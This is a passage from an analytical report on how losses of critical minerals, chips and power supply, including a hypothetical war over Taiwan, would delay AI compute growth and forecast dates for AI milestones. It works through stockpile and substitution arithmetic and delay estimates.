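The limit on the industry's growth may first be seriously tested in 2027 or 2028. Gartner expects AI servers to use 31% of data centres' electricity in 2026 and to overtake conventional servers in 2027. By the same formula, once AI's share passes about 36%, tripling AI compute in a year would push the industry's growth above the 40% limit. AI compute would then grow more slowly unless companies could break the limit, improve their chips faster or take power from other uses. The test could come later, because the IEA found that the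 electricity used by AI-focused data centres grew by only 50% in 2025. Capacity grew much faster, and the time it takes to fill new sites with servers may partly explain the difference.

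## What the cases share and how a lost supply moves a forecast date

In most of the seven cases, some prices at least doubled but the output of finished goods hardly fell. The clearest exception is China's AI industry, which has been short of advanced chips for four years. A war over Taiwan, the one case that hasn't happened, could leave the rest of the world short of them too.

| Case | Supply lost or at risk | Duration | Stocks | Substitution | Price | Output | Effect on the technology |
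|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt, 2025–26 | two-thirds of mined cobalt under the ban, a third under quotas | since February 2025 | at least four months of world use | fast, with cobalt-free batteries already on sale | up 4.5-fold, then almost halved | electric car sales rose 22% in 2025 | changed course, to cobalt-free batteries |
| Rare-earth magnets, 2025 | China's exports, a fifth of world output | two months at its worst | weeks | years for most motors | up to six times the Chinese price | some car factories stopped briefly | hardly slowed |
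| Gallium and germanium, 2023–26 | 99% of primary gallium | licences since 2023, US ban for almost a year | two months of US gallium use | years, if at all | gallium at five times the Chinese price | US gallium use didn't fall | no slowdown found |
| Helium, 2026 | 30% of world output | seven months, then a partial recovery | several months | four months to change supplier | spot price doubled | no large loss of chips found | no slowdown found |
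| US chip limits, since 2022 | the best AI chips, for China only | four years so far | up to two years of memory | many years | no good figures | Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's computing power | models months behind, but more efficient |
| War over Taiwan (feared) | 90% of new AI chips | 20 months assumed | weeks | three to five years | no estimate | world compute at a quarter of its expected level | 6–15 months late |
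| Copper, transformers and sites | nothing cut off, but demand outgrew supply | continuing | – | months for copper, years for transformers | copper doubled from 2020 to 2026 | many data centres late | changed course, to on-site power |

### Which shortages buyers could get through

One possible explanation is that buyers can get through a shortage of a material they need in small amounts by using stockpiles and paying more, but can't do the same for a complex manufactured product. The cases only partly support this.

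Paying more is certainly easy for small amounts. *Artificial Intelligence*, the study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, expresses this with a standard result from economics. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, then for small changes:

% rise in the product's cost = θ × % rise in the input's price

For gallium in a data centre, θ is close to zero. Even at 100 times its highest price so far, the gallium for a one-gigawatt site would cost about $14 million, less than 0.1% of the site's cost. High prices therefore can't stop AI companies from using such a material. They would have to stop only if nobody could sell it to them.

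Stocks give buyers time to find another seller, and they last longer when only part of the supply has stopped:

months covered = months of stock ÷ share of supply lost

South Korean chipmakers got about 65% of their helium from Qatar. If they held three months' stock, it could cover the lost share for about 4.6 months, and the switch to American helium took about four. That margin is narrow, though rationing and the containers already at sea helped. American gallium users had only two months' stock and would have run out if the ban had worked completely. Carmakers ran out of magnets because officials took longer to grant licences than the stocks lasted. Magnets are a small part of a car's cost, so this case suggests that needing only small volumes is not enough to protect a buyer.

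AI chips cost far more to stockpile than gallium, and a chip in a warehouse loses value as better ones come out.

When stocks run out, AI companies have to outbid other buyers, which works only if those buyers use enough of the product to cover the loss. If AI uses a share u of the supply and a share f disappears, AI companies can in principle still get all they need as long as u is no more than 1 − f.

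| | AI's share of use | Loss of supply that AI companies could withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, for ten one-gigawatt data centres a year | 0.07% | 99.9% |
| Copper, for 30 gigawatts of data centres a year | 3–6% | 94–97% |
| Advanced processor wafers | 12% | 88% |
| Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory | over 90% | under 10% |

This predicts the outcome better than complexity does. Advanced processors are among the most complex products made, yet AI companies could withstand losing most of the supply.

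Outbidding other buyers also requires a seller who is free to sell. Chinese companies could have afforded far more Nvidia chips than they got. Smugglers supplied perhaps a third of China's compute, so high bids still helped, but not enough to close the gap.

Complexity has more effect on how quickly new supply arrives. TSMC relieved the packaging shortage in about a year because it already knew the process, but a competitor starting with little capacity would need several years. Gallium should be easier to replace. *Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2016 estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as the world then produced. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared.

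Manufacturers more often use less of a material than replace it completely. Cobalt is an exception. Cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10% of the electric-vehicle battery market in 2020 to over 55% in 2025. For heavy rare earths, the US Department of Energy estimates that doubling the price would lead manufacturers to use about 43% less in certain magnets. Copper has cost more than 3.5 times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years without a large switch to aluminium, although engineers long expected buyers to switch once the ratio reached three.

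These conclusions rest on a few cases, all from years when AI companies had plenty of money. If investors lost confidence in AI, its developers might no longer be able to outbid other buyers. The American chip limits are the only case in which somebody withheld a complex product for years, and they applied to one country.

### Converting lost compute into months

A forecaster who wants to know how much later AI will reach some level has to allow for better methods as well as fewer chips. Epoch AI measures progress in software by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. If developers need half as much, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Multiplying it by the physical compute gives effective compute:

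effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose physical compute triples every year and efficiency rises sixfold. Effective compute then grows 18-fold a year. In the example of a 20-month war over Taiwan, the world ended up with 4.1 times less compute than it would otherwise have had. If researchers kept improving algorithms at the usual rate, the delay would be:

12 × ln 4.1 / ln 18 ≈ 6 months

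At the other extreme, researchers might need compute for every improvement, because they have to test each idea on chips. Efficiency would then reach each level only when compute did, and both would be late by the same amount:

12 × ln 4.1 / ln 3 ≈ 15 months

Between these extremes, progress depends on both chips and researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

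software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With 4.1 times less research compute and the same labour, software would progress at about 53% of its normal speed. If labour, including the work of AI systems, normally grows as fast as compute, software efficiency would fall behind by a factor of about 2.8 in the long run. Effective compute would then fall behind by a factor of 4.1 × 2.8, or about 11.5, which would take about 10 months to make up. If labour normally grows by only a factor of 1.6 a year, compute accounts for more of the usual progress, and the delay would be about 12 months.

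The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), where estimates range from no improvement (1×) to 50-fold a year. The table shows how much the delay in months depends on that rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Algorithms unhindered | Progress needs labour and compute | Progress depends wholly on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 15 | 15 | 15 |
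| 3.5× | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| 6× | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 50× | 3 | 9 | 15 |

The length of the delay depends less on the speed of algorithmic progress than on whether that progress requires compute. If it depends wholly on compute, the delay is 15 months whatever the speed of progress.

A leading AI company could lose less compute than the world does, because Epoch AI found that most AI compute goes to other users, and the company could take over some of it. If the two largest developers doubled their share from 20% to 40% during the war, their compute would be only about half of what they would have had at a 20% share, and they would be delayed by three to eight months. But they were planning to take over some of those chips anyway, so taking them early would only postpone part of the delay.

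These figures apply when compute is lost and then grows at its normal rate, which delays every later milestone by about the same amount. If compute keeps growing more slowly, distant milestones are delayed more than near ones. Suppose the growth rate of compute halved permanently, from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.7. A capability three years away would then take 3.7 years if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and six years if their progress depended entirely on compute.

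*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* shows how large this effect can be. It uses OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. It forecasts that AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a month by 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate on those tasks comes seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

### How much algorithms depend on compute

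Some of the strongest evidence for the shorter delay comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. That is less than five times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas fourfold annual growth for three years would have multiplied it by 64. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes recent gains mostly to algorithmic progress.

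Kaplan also compared three successive Claude Sonnet models. They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. This stage also takes compute, though in this case the total evidently didn't have to be very large.

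OpenAI has made progress in pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that errors in predicting a fixed set of OpenAI's code have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Growth in the supply of chips didn't speed up nearly as much. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of capability haven't accelerated as much either, so it's unclear what the faster improvement means.

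To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family use the same methods, so the differences show how much capability extra compute buys. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to algorithms. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, or 55%. The result depends heavily on the family. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, and Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes more to algorithms, perhaps 60–80% of progress, but counts compute for experiments as one of the inputs to algorithmic progress.

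Most of this evidence concerns the compute for training a finished model, not the compute for the research behind it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes, based on an estimate for OpenAI, that training takes only a tenth of the compute used for research and training together. A company could therefore train a very good model with little compute and still have needed ten times as much in total, once its research is included. Kaplan accepts that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

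The case for the 15-month delay comes mainly from the same study of compute slowdowns. The study assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and that new ideas get harder to find. Under these assumptions, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of compute. When the researchers added human labour to the model, halving the growth rate of compute reduced the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can do by about 45%, compared with 50% without labour.

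The study tested only part of this. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the length of tasks that models could do rose steadily with training compute, as the theory predicted. But models in a family share the same algorithms, so the test can't show whether finding better algorithms takes more chips. The study also assumes, rather than shows, that there can't be a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI very quickly on a fixed number of chips.

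Some algorithms also work better with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training with it was about six times as efficient as with the design it replaced at 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. The researchers extrapolated this to about 91 times at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared. If compute had stopped growing, the transformer would have improved efficiency much less.

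In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that past gains overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. But Davidson guesses that the error is small, because AI companies probably compare new methods with ones only a few months old, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

Small experiments suggest a larger effect. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The experiments left out secret methods and later stages of training,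 which may explain part of the difference.

The dispute over Anthropic's speed is also about research compute. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a reason to buy more chips for experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

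For a loss as long as 20 months, a delay of 10–12 months seems a better estimate than six or 15. Researchers can improve data and training methods on the chips they have, so progress probably doesn't depend wholly on new ones. But they probably couldn't keep up their usual pace for almost two years with hardly any additional compute, especially if AI systems do much of the research, because those systems need chips too.

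### Average and conditional delays

Forecasters have to weight a possible interruption by its probability. A 10% chance of a 15-month delay makes the average date 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 months later. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, usually moves less.

For example, suppose a forecaster's dates without an interruption follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. Adding the 10% risk moves the median later by about 0.8 months and the 90th percentile by about 3.6 months, because most of the delayed outcomes are at the late end. A forecaster who publishes only a median therefore leaves out most of the effect.

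The average delay of 1.5 months can also mislead, because AI will either arrive on time or, if the interruption happens, 15 months late. A government deciding whether to pay for chip factories outside Taiwan needs to know both the 10% chance of an interruption and the 15-month delay it would cause.

Forecasters should therefore publish a date without the interruption, a date with it, and the probability that it happens. Someone who expects an event in January 2030 could add that a long war over Taiwan has a 10% chance of happening and would delay the event by 15 months, to April 2031. A reader who thinks the chance is 30% can then work out an average delay of 4.5 months without rebuilding the model.

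Separate dates also make forecasts easier to check. If a war breaks out and AI arrives in early 2031, the forecaster was right about AI, but if AI arrives in 2031 without a war, the model of progress was probably wrong. With a single combined date, these two outcomes look the same. The AI Futures Project already makes its 2027 forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, and it could treat a loss of chip supply the same way.

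### Risks that share a cause

Several of the cases shared a cause. The 2026 war with Iran cut off Qatar's helium, raised the cost of the sulphur that Indonesia's cobalt plants need, and made data centres in the Gulf a target. The dispute between China and the United States affected AI chips, gallium and rare-earth magnets. China's suspensions of its magnet and gallium measures expire within 17 days of each other in January 2027, so a breakdown in talks could end both suspensions.

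Multiplying the probabilities of such events as if they were independent gives the wrong answer. Suppose that over some period the chance of a war over Taiwan is 10%, and the chance that China stops all exports of critical minerals is also 10%. If China would do this in 80% of wars, the results are:

| | Independent events | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 1% | 8% |
| At least one happens | 19% | 12% |
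| Neither happens | 81% | 88% |

Assuming independence makes the worst outcome look eight times less likely than it is, and it also makes a period with no interruption look less likely than it is. A forecaster who multiplies many separate chances of avoiding trouble can therefore underestimate the chances of both a normal outcome and a disaster.

The probabilities can be multiplied if each one takes the earlier outcomes into account, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders intended. Here, the chance of both events is 10% × 80% = 8%.

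Delays from simultaneous shortages don't simply add up. If a war cut packaging by 90% and memory by 50%, the output of AI chips would fall by about 90%, because each chip needs both. A war could even relieve some shortages. With few new chips to install, data-centre builders would need fewer transformers, and transformer makers could work through their backlog. Interruptions that come one after another are more likely to add up.

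*Artificial Intelligence* cites research on supplier networks which found that trouble at a single firm can spread far enough to affect total output, so small interruptions don't necessarily cancel out across an economy. Natural disasters that hit a supplier did the most damage to its customers when its product was specific and hard to replace, as TSMC's packaging is.

### Forecasts of software, chips and robots

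A supply cut would least delay milestones that depend mainly on better software, particularly if the forecast date is close. If a war over Taiwan began but algorithms still advanced unhindered, a milestone three months away would slip by about 1.5 months, and one a year away by about five months. Shortages of chips for experiments would add to the delay, but in the first months researchers would still have all the chips they started with. At a war risk of 2–11% a year, the expected delay for a milestone a year away would be at most about half a month. Bans on gallium or cobalt would make no noticeable difference in that time.

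Better algorithms don't make up for lost supply in forecasts of compute itself. A war before 2030 would delay the world's stock of compute by about 15 months, so the level expected at the end of 2030 would arrive in early 2032. The risk of a war over four years is 8–37%, which implies an average delay of one to six months. Ordinary construction delays could matter more, since Epoch AI expects longer lead times to move a trillion-dollar computing cluster from 2030 to about 2035 even without a war.

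Kurzweil's date of 2045 is 19 years away. At the same yearly risk, the chance of a war over Taiwan in that time is 32–89%. The average delay would be 5–14 months, which is small compared with the uncertainty in such a forecast. A permanent slowdown in the growth of computing would affect the forecast far more.

Forecasts of mass robot production depend most on how fast suppliers can grow. If magnet output grew by 5% a year instead of 25%, a billion robots with 3 kg of magnets each would arrive in 2043 instead of 2033. A two-month halt in exports, like the one in 2025, would hardly change these dates. But if China refused to export magnets for years, this would hold back only foreign robot makers, so a forecast needs separate dates for China and the countries that buy its magnets.
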